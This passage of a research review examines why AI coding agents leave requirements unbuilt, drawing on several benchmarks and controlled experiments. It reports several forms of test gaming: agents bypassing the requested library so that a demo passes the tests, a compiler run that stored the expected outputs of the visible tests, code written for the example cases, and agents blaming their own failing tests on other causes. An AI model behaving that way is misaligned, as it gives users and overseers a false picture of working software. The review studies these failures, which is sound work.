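Placeholders make up 14% to 30% of the requirements that each system did not fully reproduce. That is well above the 6.4% of failures that Zeng and colleagues classified as stubs, but the tasks are too different to conclude that newer agents write more stubs. An agent that copies what it sees will naturally draw a button before finding out what the button does. The grading also has no category for work that is entirely absent, so a missing workflow and one that crashes can both be graded "broken".

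Many of the gaps may also exist because the agents never saw the features in question. A second judge reviewed screenshots from each agent's exploration and found evidence that the agent had reached between 19% and 38% of the requirements, depending on the system. But even where there was evidence that Kimi K3 had reached a feature, its rebuilt version earned on average only 0.6 of the available credit, on a scale where a partial result earns 0.5.

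Xu, Yu and colleagues had four experts check 20 of the judge's assessments, and the experts accepted more than 95% of them. Twenty is a small sample for 5,555 grades, and each system attempted each application only once.

### Analyses that mix omissions with errors

Other benchmarks show that agents often fail, but not how they fail. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six coding agents 20 projects from an undergraduate programming platform, mostly in C++. An automatic judge compiled and tested each submission. It accepted 27% of the 1,768 submissions, marked 42% "wrong answer" and rejected 14% for being too slow. These percentages count every submission, so an agent that succeeded on its fifth attempt would contribute four failures.

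"Wrong answer" covers both omissions and errors. In a train ticket project, every agent built user accounts and train searches but left out the system that manages seats. In a bookstore project, agents matched parts of words, so a search for "math" also found "mathematics". Lu and colleagues describe both cases but do not count how many wrong answers were of each kind.

Their reviewers also found omissions that no analysis of the code would reveal. Some agents wrote the software and saved it in their local copy of the repository but never uploaded it to the required location.

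Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Compass*, analysed 600 failed runs from each of three models. The class "incomplete solution and side effects" accounts for between 29% and 42% of the failures, but it includes fixes that broke something else, so it is not a count of omissions alone. Misinterpreted requirements account for 30% to 34%, including runs in which the agent looked for the problem in the wrong file. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models analysed, classified the failures. The only agreement figure the paper cites for this method, 87%, comes from an earlier study by other researchers.

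In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, one recurring failure is a program that looks complete to a reader but does not work. The cause could be stubs or mistakes in the code.

*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, a news report (Faisal, 2026), gives a second-hand account of SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark that places agents in a simulated software company where 26 colleagues each know some of the requirements. According to the report, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments.

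A gap like that is unsurprising when an assignment has many requirements. An agent that has a 78% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, independently of the others, will meet all ten only 8% of the time. So a low completion rate can result from one small omission per assignment, one small error, or many of both.

Faisal also reports that Opus 5.5 obtained only 64% of the requirements its colleagues held, so it could have met the rest only by guessing. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model all the requirements at the start, test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, but the completion rate did not improve. If those figures are accurate, missing information explains only part of the shortfall.

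| Analysis | What it classifies | Counted separately as missing | Mixed with other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Unmet requirements | Absent, 32.4%; incomplete, 18.1% | Blocked by another failure |
| Wang and colleagues | Failed tasks | Change not recognised or not delivered, 27–41% (90% for Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Failures after editing every repository |
| Xu, Yu and colleagues | All requirements | Placeholders, 12–26% | Partial and broken work |
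| Xu, Deng and colleagues | Failed runs | Nothing | Incomplete solutions and side effects |
| Lu and colleagues | Submissions | Nothing | Wrong answers |
| Faisal, on SWE-CoWork | Assignments | Nothing | Assignments not fully completed |

The percentages in the third column have different denominators and cannot be ranked against each other.

### Do people leave out less?

None of these analyses classifies the failures of human programmers on the same tasks, so the nearest comparison is with studies of faults in human-written software. Duraes and colleagues found about twice as many faults of missing code as of wrong code, while Basili and Perricone found somewhat fewer omissions than commissions in the new modules they examined. Zeng and colleagues' figures for agents fall between these results, with a three-to-two ratio of missing to wrong when blocked requirements are excluded.

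But both human studies started from repairs, so they largely leave out features that nobody ever built. A fairer comparison might exclude the requirements that the agents ignored completely. That leaves 18.1% incomplete and 34.1% incorrect, so only about a third of the agents' remaining failures would be omissions. Omissions make up about the same share of failures for agents as for people, or a smaller share, depending on whether the ignored requirements are counted. These figures give no reason to think that omission is peculiar to agents, although an agent could still omit far more in total by failing more often.

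Lu and colleagues have human scores for comparison because students had attempted the same 20 projects. Agents using Claude Code, averaged over five models, scored higher than the students on 11 projects and lower on 9. The comparison favours the agents because it uses their best submission but averages all of the students' submissions. Even so, the agents did worse on all three management systems, the tasks that most resemble ordinary business software. On the train ticket system with the missing seats, the agents scored 23 out of 100 and the students 53. The scores do not show whether the students included the seats and lost points for other mistakes.

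### Causes, and rates outside benchmarks

The E2EDevBench annotators assigned root causes by working backwards from records of finished runs, so the root cause table may not show why agents omit things. They attributed 27.9% of failures to a requirement the agent overlooked and 1.9% to one it lost track of later. To tell these apart, an annotator needs some sign in the record that the agent once had the requirement in mind. An agent that read the requirement, never mentioned it and lost track of it 50 steps later would look the same as one that overlooked it from the start.

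Finding the cause requires changing one condition and keeping the rest the same. The comparison of workflows varied only the division of labour, and Wang and colleagues' experiment varied only how much of the code an agent could see. Both show that the arrangement of the work affects how much gets done. Neither tested a shorter requirements document or a requirement added halfway through the run.

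The rates also depend on how the researchers chose and set up their tasks. Zeng and colleagues excluded projects that call outside services, and their agents had nobody to answer questions or review their work. Lu and colleagues also tested agents without human feedback and note that the results may not extend to people and agents working together. Wang and colleagues selected only changes that affect at least two repositories. About 6% of the 1.7 million proposed changes they searched in real projects contained a link to another repository in the same family, so most everyday changes would not involve a second repository that an agent could overlook.

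## Controlled experiments on requirements: unstated, late or too many

Suppose a coding agent again delivers a refund service that pays out 900 dollars without a manager's approval. The shop may never have mentioned the approval rule, may have mentioned it only after the agent had written the payment code, or may have listed it among a hundred others. The finished code could look the same in all three cases. To tell the causes apart, researchers vary how much they tell an agent about the requirements, when they tell it, or how many requirements it has to meet at once.

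### Requirements that nobody stated

Requests to change existing software usually leave something unsaid. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, listed what was missing from 163 bug reports and feature requests from 31 Python and Java projects. They first asked ten experienced engineers at large technology companies which missing details most often led to incorrect code. A language model then drafted the unstated requirements for each task, using the request, the repository and the change the project's developers eventually made, and two of the researchers reviewed every draft.

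The average task has between four and five unstated requirements. One task concerns a bug in OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data. The program strips spaces from values in tab-separated files even when the user has turned trimming off. The bug report does not mention that comma-separated files must continue to work as before.

Zhou and colleagues ran six models in each of three harnesses, and the agents completed 31.5% of the tasks on average. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify, from the record of each failed run, the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. The ranges below cover the 18 combinations of model and harness.

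| Earliest stage that went wrong | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Understanding the requirements | 24.5–46.0% |
| Planning | 5.5–17.8% |
| Coding | 7.4–37.4% |

On average, 46.7% of runs failed at the requirements or planning stage, which is about two thirds of all failures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that recovering unstated requirements is the main bottleneck.

The method probably exaggerates this. An agent that misses an unstated requirement and also writes faulty code counts only as a requirements failure, because that stage comes first. Some unstated requirements, like the shop's limit of 500 dollars, may also have been impossible for the agents to infer, since only the researchers could consult the developers' finished change. And not every requirements failure is an omission, since an agent that altered the handling of comma-separated files would have done too much.

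The choice of harness also affected the diagnosis. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex and Claude Code completed almost the same share of tasks (40.5% and 39.3%), but requirements failures made up 26.4% of runs in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code. Either the harness changes how well a model infers requirements, or it changes how much of the model's reasoning appears in the record. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When GPT-5.6 Sol searched the agents' plans for the expected constraints and checks, it found 41.6% in Claude Code's records and only 24.8% in OpenCode's. Yet OpenCode completed slightly more tasks (33.0% against 32.8%), so its agents may well have considered some constraints without writing them down.

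*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents succeed if someone tells them what is missing, which SWE-RPG does not show. It used 100 jobs based on real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least 4,000 dollars. The agent starts with an incomplete request. A language model plays the client and answers questions from the complete requirements, and another model checks each answer before the agent sees it. The agent can ask unlimited questions before it starts coding but cannot contact the client afterwards. A job counts as passed only if the software passes every acceptance test.

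Li and colleagues ran two of the cheapest models under three conditions:

| Model | What the agent had | Jobs passed | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Incomplete request | 6% | 37.5% |
| | Incomplete request and the client's answers | 49% | 82.7% |
| | Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Incomplete request | 5% | 36.0% |
| | Incomplete request and the client's answers | 39% | 77.8% |
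| | Complete requirements | 71% | 91.1% |

Asking questions raised Luna's pass rate by 43 percentage points, closing 62% of the 69-point gap between the incomplete request and the complete requirements. It closed 52% of Flash's gap. When measured by individual requirements, the gap closed by more, 81% for Luna and 76% for Flash. The pass rate recovered less because an agent that finds out about four out of five requirements will usually still fail the job.

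The scores without client contact are very low partly because the tests run the software with a particular command and require output in a particular form, details the agent may have to ask the client for. An agent that guesses the wrong command name can fail every test even if it has implemented all the features. The first row for each model therefore overstates how much functionality the agents left out.

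When agents could ask the client questions, they often stopped too soon, even though the rules allowed them to continue. Li and colleagues tested nine models this way. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the initial request, depending on the model. The agents later met more requirements than this because they could work some out from partial answers and the supplied files.

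Li and colleagues also checked whether the agents understood what they had been told. After the client conversation, a separate run of the same model answered questions about the requirements without writing any code. Depending on the model, 6% to 8% of all requirements had a correct answer but failed their tests. These cases make up about two thirds of the unmet requirements for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, but about a third for Luna and Flash. The cheaper models therefore failed more often on requirements they could not fully explain.

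In one such case, Luna correctly explained that the software should report an error if a customer's past data was malformed, but return an empty result if the data was valid and empty. Its code converted the data to a list before checking it, which made one kind of malformed data look like a valid empty list. This is a coding mistake, but in other cases the agent may have overlooked the requirement. A question such as "Which refunds need approval?" reminds the model that some refunds need approval, and the run that wrote the code had no such reminder.

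### Answers in pieces and requirements in one document

How an agent receives the missing information may also matter. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, asked agents to rebuild 480 open-source projects from vague product requests. The agents could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, but the user could only give answers the researchers had prepared. The best of six models passed 38.2% of the test cases.

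On a subset of 50 small projects, Peng and colleagues also tried two conditions without questions. In one, the agent received the vague request and all the prepared answers. In the other, it received a complete, organised requirements document. Four of the six models did best with the complete document, even though the collected answers contained every detail that questions could have recovered. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5, did better in another condition.

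Agents that learned more requirements did not always produce better software either. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 recovered more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8, but its test pass rate was one percentage point lower. Peng and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly to retain the answers and turn them into a coherent project. That fits the results for the four models, but separate answers may also be harder to interpret than a document, even for an agent that retains all of them.

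### Requirements that arrive late

Some requirements reach the agent only after it has begun to code. When Li and colleagues let Luna and Flash ask questions throughout the job instead of only beforehand, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also scored lower on the questions about the requirements, so they finished with a poorer understanding of what the client wanted.

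Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused their own early assumptions with what the client told them later. Alternatively, an agent that can start coding immediately may ask fewer questions, or ask them too late to be useful. The lower understanding scores are consistent with both explanations.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues studied late requirements in 3,553 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, according to Vaughan's *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026). They replayed the agents' edits to reconstruct the code as it stood when each new requirement arrived. Over the next five edits, the agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines that they had written. The average was 29.4 lines after comparable edits in the same sessions with no new requirement. The ratio is 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82).

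About three quarters of the discarded lines had survived at least three earlier edits, so the agent was no longer drafting most of this code. Nearly half of the late requirements narrowed what the software could do, as the approval rule would, and about a third added something new. Between 18% and 22% of the sessions that started from scratch contained at least one late requirement.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In a validation sample, only 40% of the lines that the method marked as discarded had actually been discarded, because moved or reformatted code can look like deleted code. With a different way of matching the comparison edits, the ratio fell to 1.66, with a confidence interval (0.97 to 2.71) that just includes 1, or no difference.

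Jiang and colleagues classified 82% of the late requirements as preferences, and most of the rest as reactions to what the agent had built. Vaughan infers that users could have stated these preferences at the start. The label doesn't show this, because it describes what prompted the requirement, not whether the user already had it in mind. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of someone who realises that large refunds need human approval only after seeing one go through. In a transcript, that requirement could easily look like a preference.

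Jiang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 25 tasks with two agents. In some runs the agents received an extra constraint at the start, and in others they received it in a second round. Agents that had just learned of the constraint changed 9.3 lines on average in the second round, compared with 0.1 for agents that already knew it. This difference was almost inevitable, since the agents that already knew the constraint had done the work in the first round. Over both rounds combined, GPT-5.6 Sol changed fewer lines when it received the constraint late.

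The correctness of the finished software is a better measure of omission. Correctness was 95.0% with the early constraint and 92.9% with the late one, but Vaughan gives no margin of error for this small difference. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues warned agents that a constraint would follow. The warning had no clear effect on how much code the agents had to change.

Lateness seems to do much less harm here than in SWE-Clar, where the pass rate fell by at least 23 percentage points. One reason could be that Jiang and colleagues told the agents about the constraint, whereas agents in SWE-Clar had to ask. An agent told late about the approval rule can usually add it with some rework, but one that has started coding and never asks will leave it out.

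When development spans several sessions, later work can also undo earlier work. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) traces requirements through recorded projects.

Across 34 multi-session tasks, agents tended to write more of the final code for the first time in later sessions when a larger share of the requirements came up only in those sessions (a rank correlation of 0.69). Late requirements therefore tend to bring substantial new code, which can break what already worked.

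*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) measures how often that happens. Agents implemented newly requested behaviour on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases, but 11.4% of the requirements that had already passed a check failed a later one. When a stage failed its checks, agents given feedback got everything right within two revisions only 15.4% of the time. In the refund service, an agent might rewrite the payment module to allow partial refunds and lose the line that writes to the log. Someone who saw only the final code would conclude that the agent had never built the log.

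### Too many requirements at once

Even if an agent has every requirement from the start, it may omit some because there are so many. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, isolated this effect with a simple task called IFScale. A model has to write a business report that includes certain words, such as "strategy". Each word is one instruction, and the number of instructions rises from 10 to 500 in steps of 10. Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested 20 models, with five different sets of words at each step.

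A program searches the report for each word. It counts a modification error if the report contains a close variant instead, such as "strategic" for "strategy", and an omission error if the report contains neither. The omission-to-modification ratio is the number of omissions divided by the number of modifications.

| Model | Words included, out of 10 | Out of 100 | Out of 250 | Out of 500 | Omission-to-modification ratio at 100 | Ratio at 500 |
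|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% | 2.00 | 6.99 |
| o3 (high effort) | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% | 3.00 | 6.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 42.9% | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% | 4.02 | 14.29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% | 23.97 | 34.88 |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included just over two thirds of the 500 words. o3's accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 250 words and then dropped sharply, while Claude Sonnet 4's declined more steadily. Llama 4 Scout already left out nearly half the words when there were only 50.

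The ratio of omissions to modifications rose as the lists grew, though not steadily for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio was higher at 250 words (9.94) than at 500, where its figures work out to roughly 136 missing words and 19 altered ones per report.

The ratio may also be somewhat too high, because a variant counts as a modification only if it shares at least the first 80% of the required word's letters. Jaroslawicz and colleagues give "accountable" for "accountability" as an example of a modification, but the two words share only the first nine of 14 letters (64%), so under the stated rule the program would record an omission.

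Position in the list also mattered. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third, so a ratio above 1 means more errors on later instructions. For most models this bias was strongest at around 150 to 200 instructions. At 250, the ratio was 2.33 for o3 and 1.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On longer lists it generally fell towards 1 because the models missed many words from every part of the list. Ratios for short lists mean little because the models made so few errors. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about eight words across its five reports with 100 required words each.

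### Whether keyword results apply to software

Jaroslawicz and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to other tasks or to more complex instructions. The keyword test is unrealistically hard as a measure of coding agents because the model has to produce the report in a single answer, whereas a coding agent can save the list to a file, search its work for each item and add whatever is missing. Some models also wrote very short reports. When given 500 keywords, o3 produced only about 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words), so about every third word had to be a keyword for the report to include them all. It may have left keywords out to keep the report short and readable.

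In other respects the test is much too easy. A model can satisfy any keyword instruction by adding one word, which rarely interferes with the others. The manager's approval, by contrast, needs a login, a way to hold a refund and a change to the payment code. Researchers have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both kinds of task. It included 99.6% of the words on lists of 50, but its best workflow met only 53.5% of the requirements in Zeng and colleagues' software projects, which have about 58 each. The length of the list alone is therefore unlikely to explain why agents overlooked so many requirements when planning those projects.

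The models in the keyword test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists. But SWE-Clar suggests that current models still miss requirements when the list is short. Given the complete requirements, about five per job on average, Luna failed to meet 7% of them and Flash 9%. These failures include wrong code as well as omissions. Both models are cheap, so stronger ones would probably miss fewer.

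### From single requirements to a complete job

If an agent meets each of k requirements independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability p^k.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 10 | Chance of meeting all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

To have an even chance of completing a job with 50 requirements, an agent would have to meet each one 98.6% of the time.

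The SWE-Clar results allow a comparison of this formula with real outcomes. The table uses five requirements per job, close to the average of 5.1.

| Model and condition | Requirements met | Jobs passed, by the formula | Jobs passed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, client's answers | 88.5% | 54% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, client's answers | 82.7% | 39% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, complete requirements | 93.2% | 70% | 75% |
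| GLM-5.3 Flash, complete requirements | 91.1% | 63% | 71% |

The agents passed more jobs than the formula predicts because their failures were not independent. Some jobs are harder than others, and one mistake can break several requirements at once. If an agent misreads the format of the order file, for example, every feature that uses orders may fail. The failures then cluster in fewer jobs, so more jobs pass.

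The effect can be large. Suppose an agent meets every requirement in the easy half of its jobs, and meets each requirement with a probability of 80% in the hard half. It meets 90% of requirements on average, so the formula predicts that it will complete 35% of jobs with ten requirements. It would actually complete all the easy jobs and about a tenth of the hard ones, or 55% in total.

Requirements can also conflict, which makes them harder to meet together than separately. *When Requirements Interact* (2026) describes a change to the software project Iroha that had to merge signatures while keeping certain data isolated. The agent's update merged the signatures but broke the isolation. The 11.4% of previously working requirements that failed later checks point to the same problem. In SWE-Clar, the clustering of failures evidently outweighed any such conflicts, but its jobs have at most seven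 requirements. The number of pairs that could conflict grows much faster than the number of requirements, from 10 pairs with five requirements to 1,225 with 50.

Finally, p can fall as k grows. GPT-4o included 94% of the words on a list of 10 but only 49% on a list of 100, so if the formula uses an agent's success rate on a short list of requirements, it may overestimate the agent's success on a long one.

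## Experiments and measurements on tests: stopping at what is checked, and edge cases left untested

An agent often stops working when a set of tests passes. If those tests cover only part of the job, it may leave the rest unbuilt. To measure this, researchers have given some agents access to the scoring tests and withheld them from others. They have also compared agents' own test results with those of hidden tests.

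### Rebuilding a table component with and without the tests

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table for Angular, a framework for building web interfaces. The original table has about 5,800 lines of code and belongs to Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of web page components. It works with a different framework, React. The researchers asked for a library of reusable components that programmers could combine in their own pages, and explicitly ruled out a one-piece demonstration. The agents could read the original code, which served as the specification.

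Ma and colleagues scored the results with 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser, for example by clicking a column heading and checking the order of the rows. A browser cannot display a library on its own, so the tests need a demo, a small application that puts the components on a page. The original table passes all 222 tests.

Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

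- No tests: the instructions told the agent to check its work against the original and stop when it believed the work was complete and correct.
- Tests with a caution: the agent could run the 222 tests whenever it liked. It saw their names and whether each passed, but not their source. The instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
- Tests without the caution: the instructions told the agent to run the tests, fix what failed, and stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

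| Agent | No tests | Tests with a caution | Tests without the caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 222, 222 |
| GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 221, 222, 161 | 222, 221, 221 |

The 161 comes from a run in which GPT-5.5 had access to the tests but never ran them. The run's score is in the same range as the scores of the runs without tests.

The agents that were not given the tests built real libraries that failed between 33 and 74 of the 222 tests. They had written their own tests, but these checked pieces of code in isolation and never operated the table as a user would. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser but decided that its existing tests were enough.

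With access to the tests, the agents closed nearly all of these gaps, so they were capable of building the missing behaviours. They also worked much longer. Claude took 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them, and it ran the tests 35 to 114 times per run. The higher scores therefore reflect extra work as well as better information.

### Full marks for a library that nothing uses

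The task was to build a library, and a test of the demo doesn't show that the library works. Suppose the shop wants one refund component for both its website and its tills. An agent could deliver the component with a demo page that never calls it, handles refunds with its own code and passes every test. The tills would then depend on code that no test had run.

Ma and colleagues audited the delivered code for this problem by checking four table features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. A feature counted as used if the demo called the library's version. It counted as unused if the library had a version that appeared to work but the demo used its own code instead. It counted as absent if the library had no version or only displayed the controls.

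| Agent and condition | Runs that used the tests | Runs with an unused or absent part | Unused parts | Absent parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with a caution | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude, without the caution | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, with a caution | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, without the caution | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

In seven of the 11 runs that used the tests, at least one part of the library was unused or absent, although all 11 scored 221 or 222.

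To confirm the verdicts, Ma and colleagues used a form of mutation testing in which they replaced the library's code for a part with a no-op (code that does nothing) and reran that part's tests. In one GPT-5.5 run and one Claude run, the resizing feature had passed all 29 of its tests. With the no-op in place, the Claude version failed 12, but the GPT-5.5 version still passed all 29 because the demo's own code was doing the resizing. Replacing the other 11 unused parts also made no difference to the test results, while replacing two other parts that were used, as a comparison, made 15 and seven tests fail, respectively.

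The no-op check proves that the tests never depended on the 12 unused parts, but not that those parts were faulty. A programmer who tried an unused sorting component might find that it worked, so these parts are better described as untested. The only certain omissions are the eight absent parts, spread across three of the 11 runs.

Claude connected every part of the library when the instructions included the caution, but bypassed some of it in two of the three runs without the caution. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in every run that used the tests, with or without the caution. In one of these runs, it wrote a single 1,758-line file and no library.

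Claude also left out work that the tests did not measure. All three libraries it built without the tests included the file that Angular uses to package a library for publication, as well as 10 or 11 test files that Claude wrote itself. None of the six deliveries it built with the tests included the packaging file or any tests of Claude's own.

The agents' stated plans did not reliably predict what they delivered. In one Claude run, the agent planned to work out "the minimum implementation needed" from the tests, yet its library passed the audit on all four parts.

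Eighteen runs on one component cannot show how common this behaviour is. Ma and colleagues leave that question open and argue that a carefully controlled example is enough to show the behaviour exists. They also changed several other instructions when they removed the caution, so its removal alone may not explain Claude's lapses.

The audit results are also less comparable than the test scores. The agents that worked without the tests delivered no demo to score, so Ma and colleagues built one for each library and connected it to the library, which meant that those libraries could never count as unused. In one case, Claude's library had no component for arrow-key navigation, and the researchers' demo supplied some of the navigation behaviour. The audit lists that part as clean, although it was absent by the audit's own definition. The test scores depend on these demos too. After Ma and colleagues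 removed navigation behaviour that they had mistakenly added to another demo, that run's score fell from 170 to 148.

### Visible and held-out tests

Programs that pass one set of tests may fail a more thorough one. In 2023, the EvalPlus project added many more test inputs to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions, and some solutions that had passed the original tests failed the expanded set. Models typically wrote each function in one attempt without running any tests, so the failures mainly reflected gaps in the original tests. A coding agent, by contrast, can revise its work repeatedly until it passes the tests it can see, which may widen the difference between its results on visible and hidden tests.

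*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured that difference on 30 programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Held-out tests combine those features in ways the specification requires. In the refund service, one visible test might check that a customer gets a confirmation email and another that partial refunds work. A held-out test might check that the email for a partial refund states the right amount.

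Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks but often did much worse on the held-out tests. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the procedure for choosing which version of the program to develop further. The largest gaps tended to occur on the largest tasks, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

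One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It had separate code for joining two tables and for grouping rows, and each worked alone. When a query joined two tables and then grouped the rows by a column from the second, the grouping code could not find the column because the program lacked a shared record of which columns were available. An analyst could call this a missing component or an incorrect implementation of grouping. Zhao and colleagues do not count omissions separately.

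They call the gap "reward hacking", which usually means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose. The term fits one case, in which an agent asked to write a C compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the selection procedure selected the version with the higher visible score.

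Such exploits were rare. Zhao and colleagues more often found features that failed to work together or edge cases that the program didn't handle, and both can result from ordinary difficulty. Their experiment supports this. When they also let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents there had lacked information. But the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

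### Code that looks complete and does nothing

*AgentSWE* tests coding agents on building other agents. The coding agents could try their work on two example cases before delivering it, and the benchmark then ran each delivered agent on six new cases. In ten tasks, the coding agent built an agent from scratch, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In another ten, it added capabilities to an existing agent. Five more tasks, on improving an agent's score, are less relevant to omissions.

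Eleven of the deliveries built from scratch had scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases by the end of development, but they averaged 9.9 on the new cases. One contained code written specifically for the two examples.

Reading the code would not have revealed which deliveries worked. A language model rated the source code of every delivery built from scratch. With the weakest builder excluded, deliveries that scored zero when run had an average code rating of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the rest. In 58% of the recorded runs on new cases, the delivered agent failed a basic validity check, nearly always because it crashed or ran out of time. A crash can come from a missing part or a mistake in an existing one, so these figures do not measure omissions.

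The results for added capabilities are closer to a count of omissions. In 28 of the 33 runs that delivered anything, some of the requested capabilities were absent, never called, or only partly carried out. One delivery was supposed to produce five categories of output when documentation needed updating. It passed every basic check but left four of the categories empty on all six new cases. However, the 28 runs include small gaps as well as complete ones, and some capabilities that the code attempted but did not finish.

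Average scores were higher with two example cases than with none, but four did no better than two. On the PDF translation task, the average was 0 with no examples, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. On a task to turn documents into slides, the corresponding averages were 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2. Telling the builder to write further cases and run its agent from start to finish raised the PDF score from 39.2 to 48.9 and the slides score from 29.6 to 31.2. Each average comes from only three builds, and the increase on the PDF task is within the variation between builds.

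### Features that grow in stages

An agent rarely has someone else's test suite to work towards, so it decides when to stop largely by its own checks. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested those checks on features that developers had extended over time. It took 73 features from the histories of 53 software projects in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go, and divided each feature into two to ten stages. One feature begins with a command that starts a task. The second stage adds a command that starts a task and waits for it to finish, and the third lets the task take files as input.

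At each stage the agent receives a requirements document with acceptance criteria and an interface contract that lists the names, inputs and error messages the code must use. Hidden tests check the new behaviour and any earlier behaviour that should still work. The agent never sees the results. If it fails a stage, it must build the next one on its own faulty code. After the last stage, another set of hidden tests checks the complete feature.

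Ten agents attempted all 73 features. On average, they passed 62.7% of first stages but completed 28.5% of features. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of features, while the weakest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 52.1% and completed 17.8%.

Some of this fall is expected, because an agent must pass every stage to complete a feature. Agents that had passed every stage so far passed the next one 70.1% of the time. For a feature with two stages, multiplying the first-stage pass rate of 62.7% by 70.1% gives an expected completion rate of 44%, and the observed rate was 44.4%. For five stages, the same calculation gives 15%, but agents completed only 1.5% of the features with five or more stages. Those longer features may have been harder, which the calculation ignores because it assumes that all stages are alike.

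Errors from earlier stages seem to cause many of the later failures. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a successful stage and 22.6% of stages that followed a failed one. Weaker agents are more likely to fail both stages, which would produce some difference even if no error carried over. The rates were 72.6% and 29.0% when agents were compared on the same stage of the same feature, but this comparison does not remove that problem. The agents' records are more direct evidence. Wang, Wu and colleagues had three language models examine them, and by majority vote the models attributed 72.9% of failed later stages wholly or partly to a defect from an earlier stage. One of the researchers independently labelled 90 stages, and the labels matched the models' on all of them.

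Agents broke working behaviour much less often. Of the runs in which every stage had passed its tests of new behaviour, 7.3% failed the corresponding tests of the complete feature. The growing volume of requirements also mattered less than earlier failure. When all previous stages had passed, agents passed the new-behaviour tests in 75.0% of stages with 1,500 to 2,999 words of accumulated specifications and in 68.6% of those with at least 8,000.

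In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent's record contains no sign that it noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Models assigned these labels, which depend on what the agents wrote down, but the researcher's independent labels matched theirs in 56 of 60 cases.

### What the agents' own tests missed

Most agents tested their work, and in 73.8% of stages the last test they ran passed. These passes were weak evidence that the new behaviour was right.

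| Stages | Share that passed the hidden tests of new behaviour |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Agent's last test passed | 52.7% |
| Agent's last test failed | 45.2% |
| Agent's last test passed, but the previous stage had failed | 24.5% |
| Agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion | 54.9% |
| Agent's checks exercised only some criteria | 42.1% |

In 321 of the 367 stages that an agent finished with a failing test, it attributed the failure to something other than its own work. An agent can check this explanation by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but the agents did so in only 23 of the 321.

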